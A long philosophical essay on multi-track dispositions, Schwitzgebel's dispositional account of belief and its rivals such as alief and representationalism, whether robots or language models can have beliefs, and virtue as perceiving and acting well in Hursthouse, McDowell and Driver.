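A body of 1,000 kg attracts a 100 kg body 10 metres away with a force of 1,000*G* newtons, and a 500 kg body at the same distance with 5,000*G* newtons. We can generate any number of such statements by putting in other masses and distances. On this view, to have a mass of 1,000 kg is to have all the corresponding single-track dispositions.

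The equivalence is less secure in other cases. Tugby treats a disposition to break if hit or dropped as equivalent to two dispositions, one to break if hit and one to break if dropped. But on Lewis's semantics, "it would break if hit or dropped" can be true of a vase that would survive a drop, provided that the closest possibilities in which it is hit or dropped are all hits. Bird's defenders can reply that they meant from the start that it would break in either case, but then they are using the conjunction to explain what "break if hit or dropped" means.

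There is also no logical equivalence when the same stimulus sometimes produces one response and sometimes another. Tugby imagines an old house that withstands one blow and collapses under a second, identical blow. He sensibly says that the house had weakened and so had a different disposition the second time. This explanation is harder to apply to an isotope that sometimes decays when a neutron hits it and sometimes does not, if nothing inside it has changed. C. B. Martin proposed that such a thing "flutters" between dispositions, each with a definite outcome. I can't see what this adds to saying that the isotope has one disposition to decay with a certain chance. Likewise, if Anna crosses the road on Monday and freezes on Tuesday, her fear may have changed, or it may always have been a fear that could show in either way.

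Even if the equivalence holds, the general disposition may or may not be more basic than the conjunction of specific ones. Vetter argues from Coulomb's law that it is. If an electron's basic dispositions were specific ones, such as repelling another electron at exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, we would have to explain why they all fit one equation, whereas we should expect them to if charge is basic. This seems to me a strong argument for charge and mass, but it doesn't extend to knowledge of French, because no equation relates how well John Doe reads a telegram to how well he follows a joke in a noisy café. His knowledge of French may well be a conjunction even if his mass is not.

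Neil Williams defended multi-track powers against Lowe. As Carruth explains, Williams considers a rubber band that stretches by two, three or five centimetres and then returns to its original shape. He thinks the band has a single power that responds differently to different stimuli, rather than one power to stretch by two centimetres, another to stretch by three and so on. Lowe answers such cases by saying that the responses differ only in degree and so fall under one type.

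Williams also presses defenders of single tracks on how finely they divide these types. Suppose the band stretches by two centimetres for every newton of pull, so that 1, 1.5 and 2.5 newtons produce the three stretches. If each length is its own type of manifestation, the band has infinitely many powers. If the type is just "stretching and returning", a stiffer band that stretches half as far under every load has the same type of manifestation. Lowe could say that the type is "stretching by two centimetres per newton", which gives the band a single power and distinguishes it from the stiffer one. But a power whose single manifestation type is a rule for producing many different responses looks very much like what Williams calls a multi-track power.

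### When two tracks belong to one disposition

*Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, by Sungho Choi, raises Lowe's question about the electron again. Choi objects that Vetter never says when two apparently unrelated dispositions belong to a single one, and he considers the consequences for her discussion "devastating". The question matters for her own dilemma because her case against the hammer conditional assumes that a chair splitting in a warm room manifests the same disposition as a glass breaking under a hammer. Someone who thought that these were two dispositions could accept the hammer conditional for the glass's and look for another conditional for the chair's.

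Her argument about vases avoids this objection more easily, since nobody thinks that breaking at 5 newtons and breaking at 6 are unrelated. She could also reply that splitting and shattering are both ways of breaking, and that this shared manifestation makes them one disposition. But that reply doesn't work for vanity, whose manifestations include boasting, daydreaming and a sinking feeling when an eminent person forgets one's name. Philosophers apply the theory of dispositions to such traits too. For example, *Vices, Virtues, and Dispositions* (Azzano and Raimondi 2023) takes seriously the claim that virtues and some vices are dispositions that people really have. So we need an answer that works for vanity as well as for rubber bands.

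One proposal is that tracks belong to the same disposition if they have the same causal basis. This gives the right result for a rubber band's responses to weak and strong pulls, since in both cases its long, tangled molecules straighten during the pull and curl up again afterwards. But the same molecules also make a stretched band shorten when someone warms it, which does not seem to be part of what we mean by elasticity. The molecules seem to underlie two dispositions, like the electrons that make a metal conduct both heat and electricity.

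With vanity it is not even clear what the basis would be. If we describe it as the whole brain, all of a man's traits share it. If we describe it in very fine detail, boasting and daydreaming will surely have different bases. Perhaps there is a natural level in between, such as a craving for admiration that produces both. But suppose a man picked up the boasting from his father and the sinking feeling from an unhappy time at school, and neither depends on the other. By the test of a shared basis, he has two traits. Most people who knew him would still call him vain, and I am not sure they would be wrong.

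Another proposal is that dispositions are the same if they have the same triggers and the same responses. Barton, Grenier and colleagues, in *The Identity of Dispositions*, use dominoes to show that this is not quite enough. Suppose a domino falls onto two others, either of which would knock over a fourth. The same push can then lead to the same final fall by two routes, and removing one of the middle dominoes eliminates only one of them. The paper therefore also requires that the dispositions have the same basis and that each trigger lead to the same response in both.

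This criterion may be the right one for deciding whether "vain" and "conceited" name one disposition or two. But we cannot use it to decide whether boasting and the sinking feeling belong to one vanity, because their different triggers and responses are what make them two tracks. It would also separate the band's stretch under 1 newton from its stretch under 2.5 newtons, unless we describe both simply as stretching when pulled.

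Barton and colleagues propose that two multi-track dispositions are identical if they have the same parts. For example, a magnet has a power to attract when unlike poles approach and a power to repel when like poles do, and these are parts of a third, two-track power. This criterion does not specify which dispositions together make up a multi-track disposition. It does not rule out, for instance, a two-track disposition to break when struck and to block a current when someone applies a voltage.

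Vetter's argument about charge suggests a better answer for the rubber band, although she does not offer it as one: tracks belong to one disposition when a single rule gives the response to every stimulus. "Two centimetres per newton" is such a rule, at least until the band snaps. The closest we have to a rule for vanity is Ryle's remark that the vain man seizes every chance to be admired, but it leaves out the sinking feeling and doesn't specify how loudly he will boast. So there may be no general answer to Choi's question. The stretches of a rubber band are clearly tracks of one disposition, but the exercises of vanity may or may not be, and settling that would mostly take empirical psychology.

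### What each answer implies for testing

Lowe and Williams would expect the same stretches from the same rubber band. They could run the same experiments on it and disagree only about how many powers they had measured. An investigator who knows the rule relating weight to stretch can test the band with one weight and predict how far another will stretch it. She has no such rule for Anna's fear, so whether that fear is one power or four, a questionnaire cannot replace a walk in the park until somebody has checked how well it predicts Anna's response on the walk.

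Bird's view does affect what counts as having the fear. If the fear is a conjunction of tracks, anyone who lacks one track lacks the fear. An investigator would have to test every track to confirm the fear, and a single failure would rule it out. Nobody assesses fears this way. We would still call Anna afraid of dogs if she never noticed them before her friends did. It would be more natural to borrow from Manley and Wasserman and require a suitable proportion of the tracks, but then the investigator must decide how much weight to give each one, and whether ten calm walks past a spaniel outweigh one honest admission of dread.

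On Vetter's view, a single outburst shows that a man can become angry but not that he can do so easily. To find out whether he is irascible, we would need to see how often he loses his temper in varied surroundings. We would learn less from twenty observations in the same slow queue than from five spread across the queue, his home and his work, because only waiting may anger him. The investigator must also avoid changing him, since she wants to know what is possible for him as he is now.

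If a disposition is a single power with many tracks, any track can reveal it, but the usual tracks may not be enough to identify it. Carruth points out that two powers might agree on nearly all their tracks and differ only under a stimulus that we rarely or never observe. A vain man and an ambitious man may both flatter ministers, boast at dinner and collect famous friends. To tell them apart, we might have to see how each behaves towards a celebrated poet who can't help anyone's career.

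Someone who thinks a shared basis unites the tracks has a reason to intervene as well as observe. If one treatment removed Anna's dread, her habit of crossing the street and her quickness to notice dogs, without affecting each one separately, that would be good evidence of a common cause. The investigator might then infer the rest of the fear from a racing heart.

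## Belief when judgement, feeling and action disagree

Anna's words, feelings and conduct mostly agree, so we can call her afraid of dogs without deciding which of them matters most. With some beliefs we do have to decide. A convert to Stoicism may sincerely say that death is not bad and still tremble on the battlefield. A person with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife but never look for the real one. Whether such people believe what they say depends on what a belief is.

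### Belief as fitting a stereotype

Eric Schwitzgebel builds on Ryle's account of the man who believes that the ice is thin. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he calls the cluster of dispositions we associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. Something can depart from a stereotype and still count. Stripes belong to the stereotype of a tiger, for example, but a tiger without them is still a tiger. On this account, to have a belief is to match its stereotype closely enough and in the respects that matter.

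Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so and to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. These are *behavioural* dispositions. He would feel surprised to find no beer there, which is a *phenomenal* disposition, meaning a disposition to have a conscious experience. He is also ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a *cognitive* disposition. Schwitzgebel counts speech as behavioural, and both silent speech and emotion as phenomenal.

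No one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Some are more central than others, and how closely a person must match the full set depends on why we are asking. Suppose a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Her state of mind is the same whatever we ask, but we can say she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, and we shouldn't say so if we want to know whether she thinks Europeans landed there.

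Some failures to match don't count against a belief. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer his guest one, or even to admit that he has any. Schwitzgebel calls such deviations *excused*, and they are much like masks. He doubts that any rule separates them from the rest, but it helps to ask whether the person is likely to deviate in other ways too. Once the guest leaves, Joe will go to the fridge as usual. If he denied having beer with no reason to lie and no misunderstanding, we would expect other deviations and conclude that he didn't know it was there.

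Schwitzgebel also holds that only these dispositions matter, not what produces them. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he calls an account of a property *superficial* if it identifies the property with a pattern in surface phenomena, and *deep* if it identifies the property with something that explains the pattern. A superficial account of being a cat might mention fur, four legs and chasing small animals, while a deep one might mention DNA or ancestry. His view, *superficialism* about belief, counts feelings and inferences as part of the surface.

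Schwitzgebel defends his view with two imaginary cases. In the first, Andi has in her head whatever structure a deep theory requires for believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But she would guess three feet if asked, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. In the second, visitors from Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, enjoy the bargain and plan to get more molybdenum, though nobody knows what goes on inside them. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that Andi lacks the belief and that the visitors value molybdenum over gold.

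A defender of a deep theory can deny that Andi's case is possible. Most such theories require the structure to play a part in the person's reasoning, and Andi's structure plays none. Schwitzgebel answers that we should look for the largest gap between structure and surface that a given theory allows, and ask which of the two we would use to decide what the person believes. He doesn't work through the theories one by one, so he is only predicting the result.

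### Juliet

The case philosophers discuss most comes from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has critically studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. Yet when she looks at a new class, some students seem brighter than others, and the black students never do. An excellent essay by a black student surprises her more than one by a white or Asian student, even though her black students write excellent essays just as often. The bias affects her grading and how she leads discussions. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

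Her tracks do not divide neatly into a verbal one that shows one belief and others that show the opposite. Openly racist remarks shock her, so some of her feelings are egalitarian. Her low opinion of a particular essay is a judgement, and she may write it in the margin.

Schwitzgebel says that Juliet is *in between* believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, so it is not quite right to say that she does or that she doesn't. He compares her to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A simple answer may be enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes it, and a black student warning a friend about her class can say that she doesn't. A full description would list the dispositions she has and lacks, and on his view there would then be nothing left to discover about what she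 *really* believes.

Being in between is different from being unsure. Someone who was 60 per cent confident of racial equality would hesitate to assert it and not be shocked to hear it denied. Juliet asserts it without hesitation, and she doesn't hesitate much when she looks at her class either. No single degree of confidence describes her correctly in both settings.

Schwitzgebel does not think that Juliet's reactions are excused. He allows that a man trembling on a glass floor high above the ground still believes it will hold him. But the man departs from what a believer would do only in a narrow way, while Juliet does so with students, job applicants and cashiers, including in the conclusions she draws about them. This is a difference of degree, so someone could fall halfway between Juliet and the man, and it would be unclear whether even "in between" was the right description.

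Darrell Rowbottom has suggested that people like Juliet shift from one belief to another as their surroundings change. Schwitzgebel asks what she would then believe while mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also react in both ways at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Brie Gertler seems to think that such a person has both beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks saying this only confuses matters unless we specify in which respects Juliet acts like someone with each belief, and that once we have done so, saying she has both adds nothing.

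However, Juliet's case doesn't show that beliefs are dispositions. Schwitzgebel himself points out that someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations can also recognise in-between cases, because a representation may play only part of a belief's normal role.

### Alief

Tamar Gendler explains the disagreement by distinguishing belief from a second state, *alief*. An alief has a representational part, an affective part and a behavioural part, which are associated so that a trigger activates all three together. The man on the glass floor believes that he is safe, but he also has an alief made up of the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to step back. Juliet believes that the races are equal, but she also has racist aliefs. On Gendler's view, there is nothing indeterminate about what either of them believes.

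According to Schwitzgebel, Gendler's main argument is that beliefs are meant to track the truth and so change with the evidence, while aliefs change only with habit. Juliet presumably formed her opinion by reading the research and would revise it if the research pointed the other way, but her reactions in class stay the same whatever she reads.

Schwitzgebel mainly objects that this exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new lot, he may immediately head the new way when he leaves his office, without thinking about it. Ashby Plant and colleagues reported in 2009 that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically with long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. But considered judgements can be hard to change. Juliet's is tied to her politics, and many people who share her politics would be slow to give it up if the evidence changed.

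The parking example is more telling than the Obama result, because Gendler would expect months of seeing an impressive black candidate to change people's associations. She could also accept that automatic reactions sometimes follow the evidence and say that beliefs do so much more reliably. But then belief and alief differ only in degree, and it is harder to see why they should be two kinds of state.

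Another problem is that the parts of an alief are themselves tracks, and a person may have some without the others. Suppose Juliet makes an effort to grade fairly, but good essays by black students still surprise her. Gendler can say that the effort masks the behavioural part of the alief. This reply no longer works if, after a few years, Juliet grades fairly without effort but is still surprised. We would then have to ask whether she still has the alief, has lost it or is somewhere in between. So alief removes the difficulty only if its three parts are always present or absent together, and we would have to find that out by experiment.

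### Believing what one judges

Gendler's view implies that Juliet simply believes what she judges to be true, and Aaron Zimmerman agrees. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne uses the name *intellectualism* for views that prioritise belief's connection to speech or conscious judgement over its connection to action. He describes an initially attractive motive for intellectualism, which is that beliefs are intelligent states, and perhaps only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify. But unreflective responses can be intelligent too. As Schwitzgebel notes, a logic teacher can spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance, and a witty person may surprise even herself with her remarks.

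Zimmerman argues from how we treat people. In Schwitzgebel's presentation of the argument, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual. It would be silly to call Ben ignorant, or to argue with him about whether the bridge is open, as we might with someone who believed that it was. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to such people are mixed. We can criticise Ben for "stupidly thinking the bridge was still open", and we can praise Juliet's handling of the research but not the depth of her egalitarian convictions.

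Ben's case seems to support Zimmerman better than Juliet's does. When Ben sees the bridge he remembers the email and turns round, and a reminder at breakfast would have been enough to change his route. Juliet needs no reminding of her view, and repeating it to her would not change how her students look to her. Schwitzgebel treats both as in-between cases of belief, though he adds that Ben *knows* all along that the bridge is closed. He takes belief to be a tendency and knowledge to be a capacity, which Ben has even when he fails to use it.

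David Hunter holds, contrary to Zimmerman, that people like Juliet believe what their conduct suggests and are alienated from that belief. Schwitzgebel would choose Hunter's view if he had to give a simple answer, because Juliet's students deal more with her daily conduct than with her arguments. But he rejects it because sincerely arguing for equality is also a way of treating equality as true.

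He also has a moral reason for rejecting intellectualism, which he thinks encourages a "noxiously comfortable" view of ourselves. If we believe whatever we sincerely affirm, we can count ourselves free of racism as soon as we have the right opinions. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, also by Schwitzgebel, recommends a more demanding use of the word "belief" because it directs attention to how we act and react. He is open that this is an argument about which use of the word would do most good. Gendler could reply that people should worry about their aliefs just as much as their beliefs. Gendler and Schwitzgebel would make the same predictions about Juliet in the classroom, whichever word they chose.

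### Attitudes as broad traits

Edouard Machery makes a related proposal about attitudes, in the sense of likes, dislikes and prejudices. He thinks an attitude is a trait, like courage, rather than a mental state. On his view, to be prejudiced against a group is to be disposed, on the whole, to think, feel and act towards its members in certain ways. Many things can underlie the trait, including associations, emotions, moral convictions and self-control, and these need not be closely related.

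On this view Juliet has one racial attitude, and it is a mistake to ask whether her opinions or her gut reactions reveal the true one. Each reflects some of the things her overall tendency depends on. Machery's proposal also suggests why one track can change without another. If self-control makes her grading fairer, a bad night's sleep could make her grade less fairly without affecting her moral convictions.

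Schwitzgebel likewise compares beliefs to traits such as being hot-tempered, but he says less about what underlies them. Machery's position conflicts with the idea that tracks belong to one disposition only if they share a causal basis, so he needs another reason for counting Juliet's opinions and reactions as parts of one attitude. Presumably it is that they all concern the same people and all affect how she treats them. That is enough for many everyday purposes, but it doesn't ensure that one part will predict another.

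### Why the dispositions go together

Most people who say there is beer in the fridge would also look there for beer and be surprised not to find any. *Representationalists* have a simple explanation. They hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind, which retrieves it whenever it is relevant. So, on this view, the same stored representation leads people to say there is beer, look for it in the fridge and be surprised if it is missing.

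Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that Schwitzgebel's account of belief leaves the dispositions unexplained. They cite an experiment in which people told to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of cards did so faster, and with fewer mistakes, than people told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts from the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that the second group's belief about the task contains two negations, so these people have to convert "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart" each time they see a spade. Schwitzgebel could reply that being disposed to sort slowly is part of believing the second instruction, but they ask, "where do these dispositions come from?" Timothy Schroeder and Peter Carruthers have made a similar complaint, that accounts like Schwitzgebel's neglect what we might learn from science about how the dispositions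 are connected.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious task had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour the explanation that lying without a good excuse conflicted with the $1 group's belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that they hadn't lied. No one would expect this result from a stereotype for the belief that the task was boring.

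Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that Juliet has stored an egalitarian belief and a racist one in separate parts of her memory. She draws on the first in speech and conscious planning, and on the second in "low-level behaviors". This is more informative than saying that she is in between, but it doesn't obviously fit the case. Her racism does most harm when she grades an essay or chooses an office manager, and she does both consciously and fairly deliberately. To explain these actions, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would need to say when she retrieves which belief. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also defends stored representations, and points out that people may store them in a variety of formats. That gives representationalists more ways to explain a split, but they would still have to show what each format does.

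In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel partly concedes the point. He allows that a stored representation might explain why someone acts and reacts like a person with the belief, but the person would still have the belief because of that pattern of action and reaction, not because of the representation. This position is consistent, but it relies on some other account to explain the pattern.

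He also doubts that the mind contains anything so tidy. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from his latest paper on the subject, describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge. She also seems to believe, for example, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen and that there are at least three bottles in the usual place. If nine features of the description, such as brand, number and location, can each take ten values, there are 10⁹ possible descriptions. Even if Cynthia stored only one per cent of the corresponding beliefs, she would have ten million representations of her beer.

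Representationalists usually answer that she stores a few *core* beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which are *tacit*. Schwitzgebel objects that we can quickly derive many things we don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but few people believed it before doing the sum. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could tell core beliefs from tacit ones, because retrieving a belief should generally take less time than inferring it. They admit that other things affect reaction times, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this difference in time from differences in how long people take to process the words.

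None of this explains why a person's dispositions usually agree. Schwitzgebel suggests that part of the reason is that people hold one another to the stereotypes. If a man says he values his marriage but neglects it, his wife will demand an explanation, and he may change his behaviour or stop saying it. Schwitzgebel thinks we shape ourselves in this way to be predictable and comprehensible to others. This is plausible for marriage and politics but much less so for Cynthia and the beer, since nobody had to train her to look in the fridge.

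The two sides seem to expect different results from an experiment on someone like Juliet. If a single stored belief lies behind her surprise at good essays, her grading and her low expectations of a cashier's wit, then removing that belief should change all three. Schwitzgebel suspects that "a misaligned plurality" of structures, rather than a single one, usually underlies an ordinary psychological concept, in which case it might be possible to change her grading without changing her surprise. His definition of belief is compatible with either result. But he also says that talk of belief is useful because people with some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others, so that usefulness depends on how often the dispositions occur together.

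### Describing the whole profile

Owens (2014), in a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Schwitzgebel, proposes describing a person's whole profile instead of attributing separate states. Schwitzgebel already recommends something like this for Juliet, but only because she fits no stereotype well. Another of his examples suggests a reason to go further. His nineteen-year-old neighbour Ethan had an expensive new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year university. Suppose Ethan generally lived as though the truck mattered more than university. We could say he *wanted* the truck more, *valued* it more or *believed* it was more important. Nearly the same dispositions would make all three descriptions true, even though they sound like different states, so it seems pointless to ask which is correct.

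A whole profile would avoid that question, and it would show Juliet's inconsistencies instead of reducing them to a yes or no. But nobody could write one out. "Ben thinks the bridge is open" is crude, but it takes a second to say and lets his wife predict which way he will drive. An investigator who had seen Ben only at his desk would also have to guess most of his profile, and her guesses would depend on the same assumptions about which judgements, feelings and actions go together.

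### Robots and language models

A machine may lack a whole group of the dispositions that usually go with a belief. Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a robot that stores a sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H₂O" and uses it to answer questions. A representationalist could say that the robot believes this without asking whether it feels anything. Schwitzgebel counts feelings as part of the stereotype for a belief, so a robot with no conscious experience would not match a large part of that stereotype.

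Schwitzgebel's cases about aliens don't settle whether something with no feelings could still have beliefs. The visitors from Beta Hydri have feelings. The encyclopedia also describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and says that it may seem natural to credit him with beliefs like ours, but most readers will probably picture him enjoying the football. Schwitzgebel also counts Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" as believers, though they have thoughts and feelings about the weather and cannot act on them. A machine without experience would be the reverse case, with the behaviour and perhaps the inferences but none of the feelings.

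Schwitzgebel's remarks about animals are more helpful. A dog that digs by a tree may believe that a bone is there, although it will never say so. He suggests that we sometimes agree to disregard the linguistic part of the stereotype in such cases, and that this does no harm because no one thinks dogs can talk. We could disregard the part about feelings for a warehouse robot in the same way. If it finds a door locked, reports this, plans another route and stops sending other robots there, we can say that it believes the door is locked without anyone supposing that it was annoyed.

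Language models are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether they feel anything, and a model can produce the words "I was surprised" whether or not it feels surprise. Someone who heard that a model believed something might well assume that it also had the feelings that go with believing it. Schwitzgebel is disinclined to think that ChatGPT really has beliefs, partly because he doubts that it has conscious experiences, and partly because believing probably takes more consistency than it has. That consistency might require some modelling of the world and not just of language.

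We can test a model's consistency by checking whether, after saying that Ben's bridge is closed, it also plans a route that avoids the bridge, allows extra time and notices that the new route passes the dry cleaner's. A model that did all this reliably would match the behavioural and cognitive parts of the stereotype better than Ben does, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything. Since Schwitzgebel lets the purpose of the question affect the answer, he could accept that the model believes the bridge is closed when someone only wants to know which route it will suggest, but not when they want to know whether it would be surprised to find the bridge open.

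## Virtue as acting, feeling and perceiving well

We can say that Juliet half believes in racial equality, but many philosophers think a virtue requires more agreement among a person's tracks than a belief does. Oxford Bibliographies (2013) defines virtues as dispositions to see, think, desire, deliberate or act well, and adds that philosophers differ over which of these they emphasise. If a virtue requires all of them, a test of conduct can reveal only part of it. Whether someone can have some of a single virtue's dispositions to act, feel and perceive well without the others is a different question from whether they can have one virtue, such as kindness, without another, such as fairness.

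In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), Rosalind Hursthouse treats honesty as a multi-track disposition. On her account, an honest person tells the truth and doesn't cheat, but she also chooses honest friends and colleagues where she can, brings up her children to be honest, doesn't laugh at certain stories about swindlers, and is distressed when someone close to her cheats. She also acts for particular reasons, such as "that would be dishonest". A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers does what an honest shopkeeper does, but he doesn't treat the dishonesty of cheating as a reason against it.

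Hursthouse therefore calls it "reckless" to ascribe a virtue to someone on the basis of one action, or even a series of similar actions, especially without knowing the person's reasons. As with Ryle's man who took the government job, more evidence of the same kind would not settle the motive. An inspector would learn less about the shopkeeper's honesty from watching him serve two hundred regular customers than from watching him serve one tourist who can't recognise the coins and will never come back.

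A single lie can mislead her as well. Hursthouse thinks people have virtues to different degrees, and fairly virtuous people still have blind spots. Someone who is honest even when he has a lot to lose by it may be evasive about his grandparents because he is a snob.

### The virtuous and the continent

Suppose a bank mistakenly pays £500 into Dev's account and £500 into Ella's. Both report it that afternoon, so the bank's records would show no difference between them. But Dev reports it without a second thought, while Ella spends her lunch hour planning a holiday with the money and then makes herself call the bank. Aristotle would call Ella *continent*, meaning that she does the right thing by overcoming a desire to do something else. A virtuous person has no such desire.

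The bank might tell them apart by making bigger mistakes. If £500 tempts Ella, £50,000 might be too much for her to resist. But this works only if her self-control fails at an amount the bank tries, and she may be stubborn enough to phone every time.

Timing the calls might also help, but the significance of a delay depends on its cause. Hursthouse, adapting a point of Philippa Foot's, separates difficulties that come from a person's circumstances from those that come from her character. Returning a full purse that she has seen someone drop is especially admirable in a woman who is very poor, but not in one whose only difficulty is that she likes keeping other people's things. If Ella had spent her lunch hour worrying about overdue rent, her delay would be much weaker evidence against her honesty.

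Philosophers also disagree about what a virtuous person feels. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, holds that a requirement of virtue *silences* the reasons against it rather than outweighing them. When courage requires a courageous person to face danger, she does not see the risk to her life as any reason to leave, though she still cares about surviving. *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing* contrasts this with the view that virtue merely overrides such reasons. On that view, a virtuous host can accept that a cake's deliciousness is a reason to take another slice, even though fairness to her guests easily overrides it.

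A pang of longing for the cake would seem to count against the host's virtue on McDowell's view, but not on the overriding view. The overriding view is closer to ordinary judgement, since we don't think less of a firefighter for feeling afraid outside a burning house. McDowell could allow the fear, provided the firefighter does not feel it as a reason to turn back. But then an investigator could not tell from her pulse whether she was virtuous or only continent.

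### McDowell's case for inseparability

McDowell's main example is kindness. His argument for thinking that a kind person's actions, concerns and perceptions belong together is roughly this:

1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, including in situations that are new to her, and does it because the situation requires it.
2. No set of rules, applied mechanically, gives the right answer in every such situation.
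3. So her reliability depends on seeing, in each situation, which facts matter most.
4. Nobody can see the facts in this way without having formed the concerns of a kind person.
5. So nobody can reliably act as kindness requires, and for the right reason, without both perceiving well and caring.

McDowell himself goes further and identifies virtue with the ability to perceive what a situation requires. He imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friend and her awareness that the friend would welcome comfort are enough to explain what she does. But she might also have promised the host that she would come, and known that the friend's sister was on her way. She could not then decide by always ranking friendship above promises, because sometimes the promise matters more. According to McDowell, she acts on one concern rather than another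 because she sees one fact as *salient*.

McDowell supports the second premise with Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle a code of conduct is, there will be cases where following it mechanically would seem wrong even to its author. McDowell does not prove this, but it is hard to think of a rule for kindness that has no exceptions. The rule "Comfort a friend in trouble", for example, fails when the friend wants to be alone.

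McDowell argues against the suspicion that a kind person follows a rule too complicated for her to state. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who seems to have learned to add 2, but who continues the series after 1000 with 1004 and 1008. The man's earlier answers were all correct, so they could not have shown that he had a mental mechanism that guaranteed correct later ones. McDowell thinks our confidence that people won't do this rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He doesn't want to undermine that confidence, but he thinks a hypothesis about a mental mechanism adds nothing to it. This may be true even if there is such a mechanism, as with Ryle's similar argument about inference tickets.

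The fourth premise is the doubtful one, as the case of Victor suggests. Victor cheats widows out of their savings. At a funeral tea, he is the first to notice that the widow has stopped eating and flinches when her relatives mention the house. He knows that a kind person would change the subject, and he does so to win her trust. His case is consistent with the first premise, because he does not act for the widow's sake. McDowell says that an action does not manifest kindness if the agent needs some further incentive, and Victor would stop being considerate when the money ran out. But he seems to see what matters in the situation without caring about the widow.

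McDowell could answer that Victor sees her distress as an opportunity and not as a reason to comfort her, so he doesn't see the situation as a kind person would. That is true, but if seeing a fact as salient includes being moved by it in the right way, the fourth premise is true by definition, and it doesn't rule out someone who notices everything a kind person notices and feels nothing. McDowell also allows, in a note, that we can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has enough in common with our own. This may be how Victor understands a kind person's way of thinking.

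Victor's case does not refute a weaker version of the premise. Perhaps people rarely become good at noticing distress unless they have some motive for paying attention to it. Most people's motive is that they care, while Victor's is money. Psychologists could test this claim about how people learn.

McDowell has more trouble with people who see what they should do and don't do it. Imagine a nurse who realises that a frightened patient needs company, but who is tired and goes home. Like Aristotle, McDowell thinks her desire to go home clouds her appreciation of what she sees. He recognises that she might instead see exactly what a kind nurse would see, and that something else might stop her from acting. Virtue would then consist of both perceiving well and being free of such obstacles. He rejects this because he thinks the obstacle prevents her from fully seeing the situation as a kind nurse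 would. But suppose she describes the patient's fear as vividly and accurately as a colleague who stayed. The only evidence that anything clouded her view would then be that she went home.

The opposite case is someone who cares but misreads the situation. The widow's nephew loves her and fills her house with visitors to cheer her up, when she wants quiet. His case supports the third premise, because it shows that caring is not enough for acting well. It is consistent with the fourth, which says that perceiving well requires caring and not the reverse. Since McDowell thinks that virtue leads only to right conduct, he would have to say that the nephew is not really kind. Most of us would call him kind but clumsy. Hursthouse can explain why, because she follows Aristotle in distinguishing full virtue from *natural virtue*, the good-heartedness of a nice child who lacks the practical wisdom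 to know what will help.

So McDowell may be right that perceiving and caring are inseparable in full virtue, but people who lack full virtue can clearly have one without the other. An investigator who tested only what people notice would rate Victor above the nephew, and one who tested only what they feel would rate the nephew as highly as a kind person who understood his aunt.

### Virtue without correct perception

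Julia Driver rejects all these requirements. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), she defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces a preponderance of good. She compares virtue to biological fitness. Sharp teeth make an animal fitter only in certain environments, and similarly a tendency to see only the good in others may have been a virtue in nineteenth-century rural England but was not one in Nazi Germany.

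Driver's main counterexample to the claim that virtue requires correct perception is modesty. She thinks modest people underestimate themselves to some extent, so a modest pianist who is the best in the world does not fully realise how good he is. If modesty is a virtue, then at least one virtue requires a mistake. Driver points out that an Aristotelian who simply denied that modesty is a virtue would be begging the question. It seems better to deny that modesty requires a mistake. A pianist who knew exactly how good he was, but found his ranking uninteresting and never brought it up, would strike most people as modest too. Part of his modesty would be seeing correctly how little the ranking mattered.

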